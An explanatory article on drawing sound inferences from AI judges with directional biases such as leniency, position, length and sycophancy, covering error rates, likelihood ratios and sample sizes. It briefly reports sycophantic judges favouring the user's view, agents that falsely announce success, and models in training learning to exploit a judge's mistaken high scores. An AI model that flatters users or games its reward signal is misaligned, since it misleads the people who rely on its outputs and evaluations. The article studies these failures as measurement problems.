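# Drawing valid inferences from AI judges with known directional biases

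## What an AI judge's verdict is and what a directional bias does to it

An AI judge is a language model used to grade a piece of work or to choose between two pieces. The work may come from another model (a chatbot's answer, the record of an agent filling in a web form) or from a person (a school essay, a research idea). The judge's decision on one item is its verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave the practice its usual name, "LLM-as-a-judge", and found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time, about as often as people agree with each other.

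People use AI judges because human grading is slow and expensive. For *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), people spent roughly 800 hours labeling 1,019 recordings of AI agents operating a computer. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested five 2026 language models as judges, and they cost between about $0.30 and $7.30 per thousand verdicts.

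At those prices, AI judges are now used where their errors have consequences. Developers use them to estimate how often a model completes its tasks or breaks a safety policy, and *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) notes that these estimates feed directly into release decisions. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) stresses that when verdicts serve as rewards in training, a model can learn to exploit whatever the judge wrongly scores highly. Schools use AI judges too. Christodoulou and Wheadon's organisation, No More Marking, brought them into its assessments of pupils' writing a year before the two wrote *The black box of AI assessment* (2026). AI judges are also used in legal reasoning and content moderation (*LAMUS*, 2026).

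### Grading one item, or choosing between two

An AI judge can grade a single item as pass or fail, or it can compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Fiedler (2026) explains in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that grading estimates what share of a system's answers are good, while comparison estimates how often people would prefer system A's answer to system B's. The same algebra applies to both, except that in comparisons "A is really the better answer" replaces "the item is really good".

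The verdict format limits which biases can appear. A judge comparing two answers must name a winner even if both are bad, so a tendency to pass too many answers cannot affect its verdict. A bias towards the first of two answers cannot appear when the judge sees only one answer at a time.

Both formats also need a standard for what "really good" means. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, take human judgment as the truth and assume that the humans have settled their disagreements. Human judgment still depends on the rule the annotators follow. Sun and colleagues told their annotators to fail an agent that gave a correct answer without obtaining or checking it on the computer. A judge that passes such runs is lenient by that rule but accurate by a looser one. Some standards involve no human judgment. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) selected the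 model that would grade during training by how closely it matched the majority view of three stronger models. If those three share a directional bias, a grader with the same bias will look unbiased.

### Even error and directional bias

A judge that grades single items can err by passing a bad item or by failing a good one. Its error is even when it passes bad items at the same rate as it fails good ones. If one rate is higher, the judge has a directional bias.

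Inconsistency differs from both of these. When Sun and colleagues reran the same judge on the same input, with some randomness in its output, 6% to 9% of verdicts changed. To keep such chance changes out of their measure of bias, Lukassen and colleagues send each prompt twice and subtract the share of verdicts that change from the share that change when they add an irrelevant cue. Consistency doesn't rule out bias, since a judge can repeat its verdicts perfectly and still be wrong in the same direction every time.

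Zhou and colleagues use "judgment bias" only for verdicts that shift with something irrelevant, such as tone or layout, while the quality of the work stays fixed. They call it a "judgment error" when a judge misses a mistake because it lacks the knowledge to spot it. This distinction matters more to someone repairing the judge than to someone who has only its verdicts, because missing knowledge can skew errors in one direction, just as a preference for the judge's own writing or for longer answers can. The term "directional bias" therefore covers any such lopsided pattern of errors, whatever its cause.

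Five such biases come up again and again:

- Bias toward agreement, or sycophancy, is a tendency to favour answers that agree with or flatter the person asking.
- Leniency is a tendency to pass items that ought to fail; Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, call it "agreeableness", though no user's opinion need be involved.
- Position bias is a tendency to favour an answer for its place in the prompt, often the first place.
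- Length bias is a tendency to favour the longer answer even when it is no better.
- Family preference, which many papers call self-enhancement bias, is a tendency to favour answers written by the judge's own model or by a close relative of it.

You can't infer the direction of a particular judge's bias from any of these names. The 2026 models that Lukassen and colleagues tested hardly react to an answer's position, and they give padded answers lower scores. AI essay graders gave higher marks than humans did, according to Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (2026), but lower marks in work that *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites.

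An early experiment shows that a small change to the prompt can reverse the direction of a judge's bias. In *Your LLM Judge may be biased*, the small model Llama 2 classified snippets of film reviews as "(A) Negative" or "(B) Positive". Half of the snippets were positive. The model got 100% of the positive ones right but only 15% of the negative ones, so it seemed lenient. When the labels were swapped so that B meant negative, the model leaned toward "negative" instead, because it favoured the letter B. With the labels P and N in place of A and B, it got 75% of the positive snippets and 96% of the negative ones right.

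### A thousand graded items

Suppose that a lenient judge grades 1,000 items, of which 925 are really good and 75 really bad. It passes 96% of the good ones and fails 25% of the bad ones, figures at the limits of what Jain and colleagues found typical of 14 models. Rounded to whole items, the results look like this:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really good | 888 | 37 | 925 |
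| Really bad | 56 | 19 | 75 |
| Total | 944 | 56 | 1,000 |

Five quantities come straight off the table.

- The true rate, θ, is the share of items that really deserve a pass: 925 of 1,000, or 0.925.
- The judged rate, p, is the share that the judge passes: 944 of 1,000, or 0.944.
- Sensitivity, q1, is the share of truly good items that the judge passes: 888 of 925, or 0.96.
- Specificity, q0, is the share of truly bad items that the judge fails: 19 of 75, or 0.25.
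- Discrimination, J, is q1 + q0 − 1, here 0.21. Statisticians know it as Youden's J.

J is the difference between the rates at which a judge passes good and bad items. This judge passes 96% of the good items and 75% of the bad ones, so its J is 0.21, and only this difference makes its verdicts informative about which items are good. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that passes good and bad items at the same rate.

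Someone who holds only the verdicts sees only the bottom row, and so knows p and nothing else on the list. The other four quantities need trusted labels. What ties them together is a formula that both Lee and colleagues and Fiedler start from:

p = θ × q1 + (1 − θ) × (1 − q0)

The first term is the share of items that are good and rightly passed, and the second is the share that are bad and wrongly passed. Here p = 0.925 × 0.96 + 0.075 × 0.75 = 0.888 + 0.056 = 0.944. In the extreme case given by Lee and colleagues, the judge passes everything, so q1 is 1 and q0 is 0. Then p equals 1 whatever the true rate is, and the average carries no information about that rate.

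People most often quote a judge's overall accuracy. This judge is right on 888 good items and 19 bad ones, which makes 907 of 1,000, or 90.7%, but it passed 56 of the 75 bad items, about three in four. Its accuracy is high despite these errors because good items outnumber bad ones by about twelve to one, so the figure depends mostly on how it grades good items. A judge that passed all 1,000 items without reading them would be more accurate, at 92.5%.

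Choosing a judge by its accuracy can lead people to pick the wrong one. Collot and colleagues compare two judges on 1,000 items, of which 8.3% were safety violations. One was 90% accurate and caught 57% of the violations; the other was 85% accurate and caught 76%. The second judge has the higher J, 0.61 to 0.49, despite its lower accuracy. Collot and colleagues recommend reporting balanced accuracy, the average of q1 and q0, which ranks judges in the same order as J. The lenient judge in the table has a balanced accuracy of 60.5%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

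A second judge could have the same 90.7% accuracy as this one but err at the same rate on good and bad items, so that q1 and q0 are both 0.907. On the same 1,000 items, it would catch 68 of the 75 bad ones and have a J of 0.81, so it would distinguish good items from bad far better than the lenient judge does. But it would also wrongly fail 86 good items and wrongly pass only 7 bad ones, so its judged rate would be 84.6%, about 8 points below the true rate, while the lenient judge's is off by only 2 points.

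Equal error rates in both directions cancel out in an average only when good and bad items are equally common. The number of wrong passes has to match the number of wrong fails, and those numbers depend on how many bad and good items there are. The lenient judge's 56 wrong passes happen to be close in number to its 37 wrong fails. If half of the items were bad, the evenly erring judge would report exactly 50%, and the lenient one would report 85.5%. So a judged rate near the truth is poor evidence that the judge is good, and even a good judge can miss the true rate.

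### Three uses for a biased judge's verdicts

One use of a verdict is as evidence about a single item. The strength of that evidence is given by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the verdict if the item is good divided by its probability if the item is bad. A pass from the lenient judge is weak evidence that the item is good, because its ratio is only 0.96 / 0.75, or 1.28. A fail is fairly strong evidence that the item is bad, because its ratio is 0.04 / 0.25, or 0.16, so a bad item is about six times as likely as a good one to fail.

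Another is to treat the average as a bound, an upper or lower limit on the true rate under stated assumptions. A lenient judge's average is a ceiling only if the true rate is at or below the break-even rate, where wrong passes and wrong fails cancel and p equals θ. For this judge the break-even rate is 94.9%. The true rate in the table is 92.5%, so the judge's 94.4% is a valid ceiling. If 97% of the items were good, there would be so few bad ones to pass wrongly that the judge would pass only 95.4% of items, and its average would understate the true rate even though the judge is lenient.

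The most ambitious use is to correct the average and treat the result as an estimate. This requires measuring q1 and q0 on a calibration set, which is a set of items with trusted labels, usually human ones, and then solving the formula above for θ. With the lenient judge's exact error rates, this turns 94.4% back into 92.5%. In practice, the rates come from a limited sample and have to carry over to the items in question. They may not if the judge has differential error, meaning error rates that differ between the groups or systems under comparison. For example, a judge that is more lenient toward its own model family has one q0 for that family and another for other models.

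## Establishing which way a judge errs, and by how much

To find out which way a judge errs, someone has to test it on items whose correct verdicts they already know, or change something that shouldn't affect the verdict and see whether it does.

### Known good items and known bad items

The most direct test measures the judge's accuracy on items with trusted labels. Its accuracy on the good items estimates q1, and its accuracy on the bad items estimates q0. The judge is lenient if q0 is lower than q1, and strict if q0 is higher.

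Raw error counts are less reliable because they depend on the mix of items. Sun and colleagues pooled the errors of 27 judges on recorded runs of computer-using agents, and wrong passes outnumbered wrong fails by three to one. But 57% of the runs were failures, so even judges with equal error rates would have made about 1.3 wrong passes for every wrong fail. Adjusted for that imbalance, the judges were still about 2.3 times as likely to pass a bad run as to fail a good one.

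Refusals can distort the result too. In *UDHRBench* (2026), language models judged whether chatbots' answers violated human rights. One judge, Fanar, had a safety filter that often made it refuse to give a verdict, disproportionately when the answer was a violation. An estimate of q0 that leaves out such refusals covers only the violations the judge gave a verdict on. Reporting refusals as a separate outcome, for both good and bad items, is safer.

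### Planted errors, reversed orders and padded answers

If labeled bad items are scarce, a tester can make some by inserting errors into good ones. Lee and colleagues use "4+7=3" as a simple example of a bad item. The judge's pass rate on the altered copies shows how often it misses that kind of error.

Planted errors may not resemble natural ones, which limits this test. In the study by Sun and colleagues, two-thirds of the judges' mistakes were passes for runs that had left the task incomplete. The judges relied heavily on the agent's account. Removing the text of its thoughts and actions changed 22.7% of verdicts, while changing the screenshots altered only 5% to 7%. A judge like this might catch every planted arithmetic error and still pass a failed run that ends by announcing success, so a false announcement of success is a better error to plant.

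The other tests change something irrelevant. To test for position bias, the tester shows the judge each pair of answers in both orders. Suppose the verdict changes with the order in 20 of 100 pairs. If the judge picked whichever answer came first in 15 of those pairs and whichever came second in 5, it leans toward the first position. If the split is 10 and 10, the judge is unstable but favors neither position. The share of verdicts that change is 20% in both cases, so it can't distinguish them.

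Some published measures of position bias leave out the direction. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) audited 21 judges from nine providers in March and April 2026, collecting about 541,000 verdicts. They measured bias as the absolute difference between the first position's share of wins and 50%, which gives the size of the preference but not which position benefits. Getting the same verdicts when rerunning a judge doesn't rule out bias either, since Qwen 3 8B gave the most repeatable verdicts of the judges they reran and had the largest position bias of all 21.

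Zhou and colleagues planted irrelevant cues, such as a confident tone or an authoritative citation, to favour the worse of two answers. They then counted how many verdicts changed from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right. If a cue has no effect, chance should produce about as many changes in each direction. GPT-3.5 Turbo made 1,087 changes from right to wrong and only 118 from wrong to right, so the cues clearly influenced its verdicts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's counts were 384 and 291, so most of its changes cancel out. Over all 4,504 pairs, the net shift toward the wrong answer was about 22% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 2% for Claude. The study's main measure, the share of initially right verdicts that turn wrong, is 35% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 10% for Claude. This measure makes Claude look worse than the net shift does because it counts chance changes in only one direction.

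A length test needs answers that differ in length but not in quality. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) used a language model to expand 50 short answers without adding facts, so an unbiased judge should call each original and its expansion a tie. Another 25 pairs matched a full answer with a copy cut to about 40% of its length, so the longer answer was better. A judge that prefers the full answers to the cut ones, but doesn't prefer the padded ones, is responding to content. If it prefers the longer answer in both tests, it may be responding to length.

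The tester also has to check which answer is longer. In 16 of Soumik's 50 pairs, the "expanded" answer was shorter than the original. An earlier version of the analysis assumed that the answer in the first position was always longer, which inflated the bias scores.

### Separating undue agreement from a reasonable update

To test for sycophancy, the tester can submit the same item twice, once with the user calling it good and once with the user calling it bad. Testing both views shows more than testing one, because a judge might be swayed by praise but not by criticism, and its sycophancy would then also make it lenient.

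A change of verdict isn't necessarily a fault, though. If a user who has run a program says that it works, a sensible judge should treat that as some evidence. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, try to separate this kind of reasonable update from undue agreement. They ask a model how probable an outcome is under three conditions:

- The prompt gives no opinion.
- The prompt says that a named third party predicts the outcome.
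- The prompt says that the user predicts it.

The change in the model's probability when a third party's opinion is added shows how much the model is influenced by somebody holding that view. If the same view changes the probability more when it comes from the user, Atwell and colleagues count the extra change as sycophancy. They measure it in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), because ratios of probabilities become extreme when the starting probability is very small.

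One study tested six models on tasks without a certain answer, such as predicting how a conversation will end or judging whether an action is moral. GPT-4o mini moved by 0.398 in total, but 0.323 of that came with a third party's opinion. With a simple before-and-after test, the whole shift would have looked like sycophancy, although about four-fifths of it had nothing to do with the user. Llama 3.2 3B hardly responded to the third party but then moved by 0.624 toward the user, enough to turn a probability of 50% into about 65%.

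The third-party condition is an imperfect control. Atwell and colleagues point out that mentioning only one outside opinion may hint that the user shares it, so some sycophancy may already be present in that condition. The comparison can also err in the opposite direction, because a user may know more about the item than a stranger does, and then it is reasonable to give the user's opinion some extra weight. The method works best when the prompt gives the user and the third party the same knowledge.

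BASIL's other measure asks whether the model's final probability follows from its own beliefs. Call the outcome X and the evidence E. The model states how probable X is before it sees the evidence, and how probable the evidence would be if X were true and if it were false. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the model ought to reach:

P(X given E) = P(E given X) × P(X) / [P(E given X) × P(X) + P(E given not X) × (1 − P(X))]

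Suppose that a model gives X a probability of 40% before seeing the evidence, and rates that evidence 60% likely if X is true and 30% likely if X is false. Its estimate should then rise to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.18), or 57%. If its estimate is 60% without the user's opinion and 70% when the user favours X, the opinion has moved it further from 57%. But if the model reacts too little to the evidence and its estimate without the opinion is only 45%, the same 10-point push brings it to 55%, which is closer to 57%.

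Atwell and colleagues found that the user's opinion generally increased models' error when they had already moved too far, and usually reduced it when they had moved too little. These effects nearly cancelled for GPT-4o mini, so its overall error barely changed. A judge can therefore be sycophantic without its average error going up. This measure needs no labels, which is useful for matters of opinion, but it tests only whether a model is consistent with itself, so a model with badly wrong beliefs can still score perfectly.

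A judge that gives verdicts instead of probabilities can be tested under the same three conditions by comparing its pass rates. If it passes 60% of items with no opinion in the prompt, 66% when a colleague likes them and 78% when the user does, then 12 points of the 18-point increase depend on the opinion being the user's.

### The same bias can run in either direction

Sun and colleagues plotted q1 against q0 for each of their 27 judges. Most were lenient, a smaller group was strict, and the best judges showed little bias either way. The table gives the rates for six of the judges, in percent, on the full set and on a subset of 284 hard cases.

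| Judge | q1, full set | q0, full set | q1, hard set | q0, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 99.8 | 46.3 | 98.8 | 1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.7 | 45.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 93.8 | 80.2 | 79.1 | 46.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.3 | 87.0 | 62.8 | 63.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 82.5 | 87.2 | 48.2 | 62.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9 | 87.2 | 47.7 | 64.6 |

A judge's developer doesn't reliably predict which way it errs. Anthropic's Sonnet was lenient, but its Haiku was strict. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was lenient, while the later GPT-5.4-mini was strict. In *UDHRBench*, Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed more violations than they wrongly flagged, and ChatGPT did the reverse.

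Length bias also varies from judge to judge. Soumik scored each judge by the share of padded pairs in which it chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter. Three judges preferred the longer answer, with scores from 0.24 to 0.44. Claude Sonnet 4 leaned toward the shorter one, with a score of −0.12, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. On the truncated pairs, all five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time.

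### Why measures of length bias disagree

Norman and colleagues got a very different result. They measured length bias as the correlation between the difference in two answers' lengths and the judge's verdict, and all 21 of their judges, including all five of Soumik's, scored below 0.011. They used 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers with human preferences.

| Judge | Soumik: net preference for the longer answer | Norman and colleagues: correlation of length with verdict |
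|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.0035 |

One likely reason is that Soumik's pairs are equal in quality by design, so no difference in quality can outweigh length. Real answers often differ in quality, and a judge may use length only when the difference is small. If one pair in ten is that close, a net preference of 0.44 on those pairs averages out to about 0.04 over the whole set.

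Among real answers, the longer one may be better because it is more complete, so a correlation between length and a judge's verdicts can't separate a preference for length from a preference for completeness. The natural comparison is with people's preferences on the same pairs. If people tended to prefer the longer answers, a judge whose verdicts had no correlation with length would favor shorter answers more than people do.

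The correlations are also too small to rank the judges. With 2,391 pairs, chance typically produces a correlation of about 0.02, positive or negative, so the difference between 0.001 and 0.010 could easily be due to chance.

Other studies measure different effects. Zhou and colleagues lengthened the worse answer, so a changed verdict meant that length had overcome a difference in quality. This changed 11% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's initially correct verdicts and 74% of those from Auto-J-13B, a model trained specifically to judge. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, added the same harmless filler text to answers, which tests whether a judge tolerates obvious padding. Their bias score was 0.547 for the smallest Qwen3 model and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models.

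Norman and colleagues recommend emphasizing length bias less when validating judges that compare pairs, though they caution that they tested only one rubric. Their evidence suggests that length explained little of the verdicts on MT-Bench. But comparing a wordy system with a terse one of similar quality is much more like Soumik's test, where length mattered a lot for three of the five judges.

### How many bad items a test needs

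Suppose that a judge passes 5 of 20 truly bad items. The estimate of q0 is 75%, but the 95% interval runs from 53% to 89%. If it passes 50 of 200, the estimate is the same and the interval narrows to between 69% and 80%. These are Wilson intervals, which Zhou and colleagues also use and which behave well in small samples. For an observed share r among n items, the limits are:

[r + z²/2n ± z × √(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

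The interval's width shrinks with the square root of n, so ten times as many items make it only about a third as wide. If a judge's q0 is near 75%, estimating it to within 10 points either way takes roughly 70 bad items, and estimating it to within 5 points takes nearly 300.

To establish which way a judge errs, the tester must compare its error rates on bad and good items. If a judge wrongly passes 25% of bad items and wrongly fails 15% of good ones (30 of 200), the difference is 10 points toward leniency. With only 20 bad items, the 95% interval for that difference runs from −5 to +32 points, so the judge could still be slightly strict. With 200 bad items, the interval runs from +2 to +18 points, so the judge is lenient.

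A large bias shows up with far fewer items. The lenient judge in the earlier example of 1,000 items passed 75% of the bad ones and failed 4% of the good ones. If it passed 15 of 20 bad items in a test, the lower limit on its rate of wrong passes would be 53%, far above 4%. Twenty bad items are enough to show which way this judge errs, but far too few to measure q0 precisely.

Soumik's length scores come from only 50 pairs. Claude's −0.12 is a net difference of six pairs, which could easily be due to chance unless nearly all the other pairs were ties. The scores of +0.40 and +0.44 are too large to be due to chance.

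If 7.5% of items are bad, as in the earlier example, a tester who labels items at random needs about 2,700 labels to find 200 bad ones. Lee and colleagues set separate sample sizes for good and bad calibration items, so a tester can collect extra bad ones. But the tester shouldn't look for them only among the items that the judge failed, because the judge has caught every bad item in that group and q0 would come out at 100%.

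### What makes a measured bias expire

An estimate of q0 or of a preference for length applies to a particular model, prompt, task and set of items. If any of these changes, the estimate may no longer hold.

Norman and colleagues warn that providers sometimes update hosted models without telling users. Soumik's tests, run between April and June 2025, used GPT-4o and both Gemini models under general names that could later point to different versions. The results may not hold for the models that have since replaced the ones tested.

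Even a deliberate upgrade may not make a judge more accurate. Yang and colleagues kept the answers fixed and changed the judge. Replacing the smallest Qwen3 model with the largest raised accuracy from 46% to 68% on LLMBar, a set of comparisons designed to mislead judges with attractive but worse answers. On another set, PandaLM, accuracy stayed at about 77%.

A new rubric or prompt can reverse a bias. When Soumik asked the judges to reason step by step, GPT-4o went from near neutral on length to preferring the longer answer by 0.26, and Claude's score changed from −0.12 to +0.06. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) told small models to be lenient or strict when checking answers against a reference. The lenient instruction cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 87% to 77% because the model began to accept wrong answers. The strict instruction cut Phi-4-mini's accuracy from 88% to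 76% when the model reasoned at length, because it rejected correct answers. Neither instruction had much effect on Qwen3-14B when it gave one-word verdicts.

The direction and size of a bias can also differ between tasks. Soumik tested whether judges preferred answers with headings and bullet points to the same content in plain prose. GPT-4o favoured the formatted version by 0.40 on factual questions and the plain version by 0.45 in creative writing. Each figure comes from only 20 comparisons, but the gap between them is very large. Norman and colleagues found that reversing the order of the answers changed 8% of Llama 3.3 70B's verdicts on MT-Bench and 25% on JudgeBench, whose questions have objectively correct answers.

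A change in the mix of items is the easiest to overlook. On the hard cases collected by Sun and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6's q0 fell from 80% to 46% because the failures were harder to recognize. The hard set also contains a larger share of failed runs, but q0 doesn't depend on that share. In essay grading, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* cites evidence that AI graders penalize minor errors that human markers discount, so a grader may look strict on essays full of small slips and less strict on others.

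The mix of failures can shift as the system under test improves. Suppose a judge catches 95% of obvious failures and 45% of subtle ones, and the two are equally common. Its q0 is 70%. If the developers then fix all the obvious failures, q0 drops to 45%, and the unchanged judge passes 55% of bad items instead of 30%.

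## Weighing a single verdict given with or against the judge's bias

Someone can work out how far a single verdict should change their opinion of an item if they know the judge's error rates and can estimate how likely the item was to be good before the verdict.

### What one pass or one fail is worth

The likelihood ratio of a verdict follows directly from q1 and q0:

- for a pass, q1 / (1 − q0)
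- for a fail, (1 − q1) / q0

For the lenient judge in the earlier example, with a q1 of 96% and a q0 of 25%, the ratios are 1.28 for a pass and 0.16 for a fail. A pass therefore favors "good" by 1.28 to 1, and a fail favors "bad" by 6.25 to 1 (1 divided by 0.16).

Bayes' rule then takes a single multiplication, if the starting estimate is in odds (the chance that the item is good divided by the chance that it is bad):

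odds after the verdict = odds before × likelihood ratio

In the example, 925 items were good and 75 were bad, so the odds that an item was good were 12.3 to 1. A fail is fairly strong evidence that an item is bad, but it only lowers those odds to 1.97 to 1, so a failed item still has a 66% probability of being good. If only half of the items had been good, the same fail would leave a probability of 14%.

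| Chance of being good beforehand | After a pass | After a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 92.5% | 94.0% | 66.4% |
| 80% | 83.7% | 39.0% |
| 50% | 56.1% | 13.8% |
| 20% | 24.2% | 3.8% |

A single business plan or essay has no batch to supply the first column. The share of comparable pieces that turned out well is a reasonable substitute, and trying two or three values will show whether the answer depends on them.

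A fail from a less lenient judge can be weaker evidence that an item is bad. Of the 14 judges that Jain and colleagues tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most bad items (53.5%) but passed the fewest good ones (83.8%). Its J is higher than the lenient judge's (0.37 against 0.21), but a fail from it multiplies the odds that an item is bad by 3.3, about half the lenient judge's factor. A pass from it multiplies the odds that an item is good by 1.8.

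Leniency alone doesn't make a judge's fail verdict strong evidence that a run was bad. On the hard cases in *OSReward*, Qwen3-VL-30B was extremely lenient, failing only 1.5% of the bad runs, but it also failed 1.2% of the good ones. A fail was therefore only 1.25 times as likely for a bad run as for a good one.

The strength of a fail as evidence depends heavily on 1 − q1, the rate at which the judge wrongly fails good items, which is usually small and hard to estimate. If a tester sees 4 wrong fails among 100 good items, the 95% interval for that rate runs from 1.6% to 9.8%. Even if the tester knew q0 exactly, the likelihood ratio for a fail could then be anywhere from 2.5 to 16. Testers who worry about leniency tend to collect bad items, but they need good ones to estimate 1 − q1.

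A pass from a strict judge is stronger evidence than a fail. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested language models as reviewers of hardware designs written in code, and found that they rarely missed bugs but routinely rejected correct designs. If a strict judge had the lenient judge's two rates swapped, a pass would favor "good" by 6.25 to 1, while a fail would favor "bad" by only 1.28 to 1.

### Checking that the estimates average out

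A person's estimate before reading a verdict must equal the average of the estimates they would hold after each possible verdict, weighted by how likely each verdict is. Otherwise, they could predict which way their estimate would move on average, and they should have moved it already.

The lenient judge meets this condition. If the estimate starts at 92.5%, a pass has a 94.4% chance and raises it by 1.5 points, while a fail has a 5.6% chance and lowers it by 26. Weighted by their probabilities, these changes average to zero. The same holds if the estimate starts at 50%, where a pass has an 85.5% chance and raises it by 6 points, while a fail has a 14.5% chance and lowers it by 36.

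"Discount its praise, believe its criticism" is common advice about lenient judges. It points in the right direction, but taking it literally makes estimates too low on average. Suppose someone starts with a 50% chance that an item is good, ignores every pass, and gives every fail its full weight. They stay at 50% after a pass and drop to 14% after a fail, for an average of 45%, five points lower than before they consulted the judge. If they take "believe" to mean that a failed item is certainly bad, the average falls to 43%.

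If a fail from a biased judge is evidence about an item's quality, a pass is too. A pass is uninformative only when the judge passes good and bad items equally often (J = 0), and then it also fails them equally often, so a fail is uninformative too.

Ignoring the passes causes a larger error as the number of verdicts grows. Suppose ten such judges, with independent errors, grade one item and nine of them pass it. The nine passes together favour "good" by 9.2 to 1, and the fail multiplies that by 0.16, so the ten verdicts favour "good" by about 1.5 to 1. Someone who ignored the passes would think the evidence was 6.25 to 1 against "good".

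### Reasons chosen to support a verdict

If a judge is even slightly more likely to pass a good item than a bad one, a pass without reasons can only raise the estimated probability that the item is good. But AI judges usually give reasons too, and a pass with weak reasons can be evidence against the item.

In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky considers a "clever arguer" who says only true things but chooses which ones to mention. One of the essay's examples is a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with both equally likely. Somebody flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. Yudkowsky's point is that the right conclusion depends on how the speaker chose what to report:

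- If the speaker picked those three flips before seeing any results, the report favours the heads-biased coin by 8 to 1, for a probability of 89%.
- If the speaker names three heads at random whenever there are at least three, the report shows only that there were three to name. That favours the heads-biased coin by 1.4 to 1, or 59%.
- If the speaker names every head, the other seven flips were tails, and the probability is 6%.

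A judge that must list three strengths is much like a speaker who always names three coin tosses that came up heads. The list shows that the essay had three strengths to name, which is true of many bad essays.

Gwern's *Biased information as anti-information* extends this point. If the best arguments an advocate presents are mediocre, the listener learns that the advocate had nothing better. Gwern reproduces a discussion with a toy calculation in which arguments for a claim have an average quality of 1.05 if the claim is true and 0.95 if it is false, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both cases. An advocate has ten arguments and presents the best four, which score 1.10, 1.09, 1.08 and 1.07.

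Taken at face value, those four arguments favour the claim by 2.3 to 1. But the six the advocate left out must all score below 1.07, which is less likely if the claim is true, and that multiplies the odds by 0.17. The overall ratio is 0.40, so the four decent arguments count against the claim. If the advocate had only six arguments to choose from, only two were left out, and the same four favour the claim by 1.29 to 1.

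Gwern thinks, but doesn't prove, that updates like these still average to zero. This is true for a listener who has assigned a probability to everything the advocate might say. Faint praise lowers that listener's estimate only because they expected stronger praise, which would have raised it.

*The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters* (Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce, 2013) presents a rational model in which negative information about a candidate can strengthen a good opinion of them. People may not behave this way, however. Gwern cites five experiments with more than 10,100 participants in which corrections never strengthened the belief they were meant to correct.

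Reducing the advocate's stock from ten arguments to six changed the sign of the evidence, and nobody knows how many arguments a language model "had". Demski also argues, in *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard*, that the Bayesian treatment of filtered evidence itself has a mathematical problem. So it's probably unwise to assign an exact evidential weight to the reasons in a judge's review.

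A judge's bias doesn't justify ignoring its arguments. A convincing case is usually harder to make for a false claim than for a true one, so its existence is weak evidence that the claim is true. If a prosecutor lists ten named witnesses, there are still ten witnesses. Yudkowsky also warns against using "that argument was filtered" to dismiss whatever one dislikes.

A judge's reasons stop being evidence for its verdict only if it could have argued equally well for the opposite one. Language models can come close to that. *I Trust LLMs More When They Tell Me I'm Wrong* (Willems, August 2026) describes asking a model why a startup should pursue larger customers and then why it should stay with smaller ones, and says the model can argue both persuasively. Anyone can test this on their own question by asking the model to argue for the opposite verdict. If that case is just as good, the reasons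 given for the original verdict add no evidence for it.

### A low bar makes a fail stronger

If somebody has measured q1 and q0 properly for the judge and items in question, the likelihood ratios give the weight of a verdict, whatever the cause of the bias. More often, people know only that a judge is lenient. Whether its fail verdicts deserve extra weight then depends on why it is lenient.

One possible cause is a low bar. The judge forms some impression of each item's quality and passes everything above a threshold, and the threshold is too low. Signal-detection theory describes this case with two numbers, for which *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas. For a judge, they become:

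d′ = z(q1) − z(1 − q0)

c = −½ × [z(q1) + z(1 − q0)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. The first number, d′, is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average impressions of good and bad items. The second, c, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between those averages, and a negative c means the judge is lenient. The lenient judge has a d′ of 1.08 and a c of −1.21.

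The judge's impressions could follow a normal curve centred on 0 for bad items and one centred on 1.08 for good items, both with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows what happens when only the judge's threshold moves.

| Threshold | q1 | q0 | Pass favours "good" by | Fail favours "bad" by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.54 (neutral) | 70% | 70% | 2.4 to 1 | 2.4 to 1 |
| −0.67 (the lenient judge) | 96% | 25% | 1.28 to 1 | 6.25 to 1 |
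| −1.28 (more lenient still) | 99.1% | 10% | 1.1 to 1 | 10.9 to 1 |

As the threshold drops, an item has to look worse to fail, so a smaller share of the items that fail are good. The judge gives fewer fails, and each one is stronger evidence that the item is bad, even though the judge is no better at telling good items from bad in the bottom row than in the top one.

This result depends on the shape of the curves. If good items vary more than bad ones, some good items will look terrible, such as a correct proof that uses a strange method. For example, if the good items' curve is 1.5 times as wide as the bad items' curve, a fail at the most lenient threshold favors the item being bad by 1.7 to 1, slightly less than the 2.0 to 1 at the neutral threshold.

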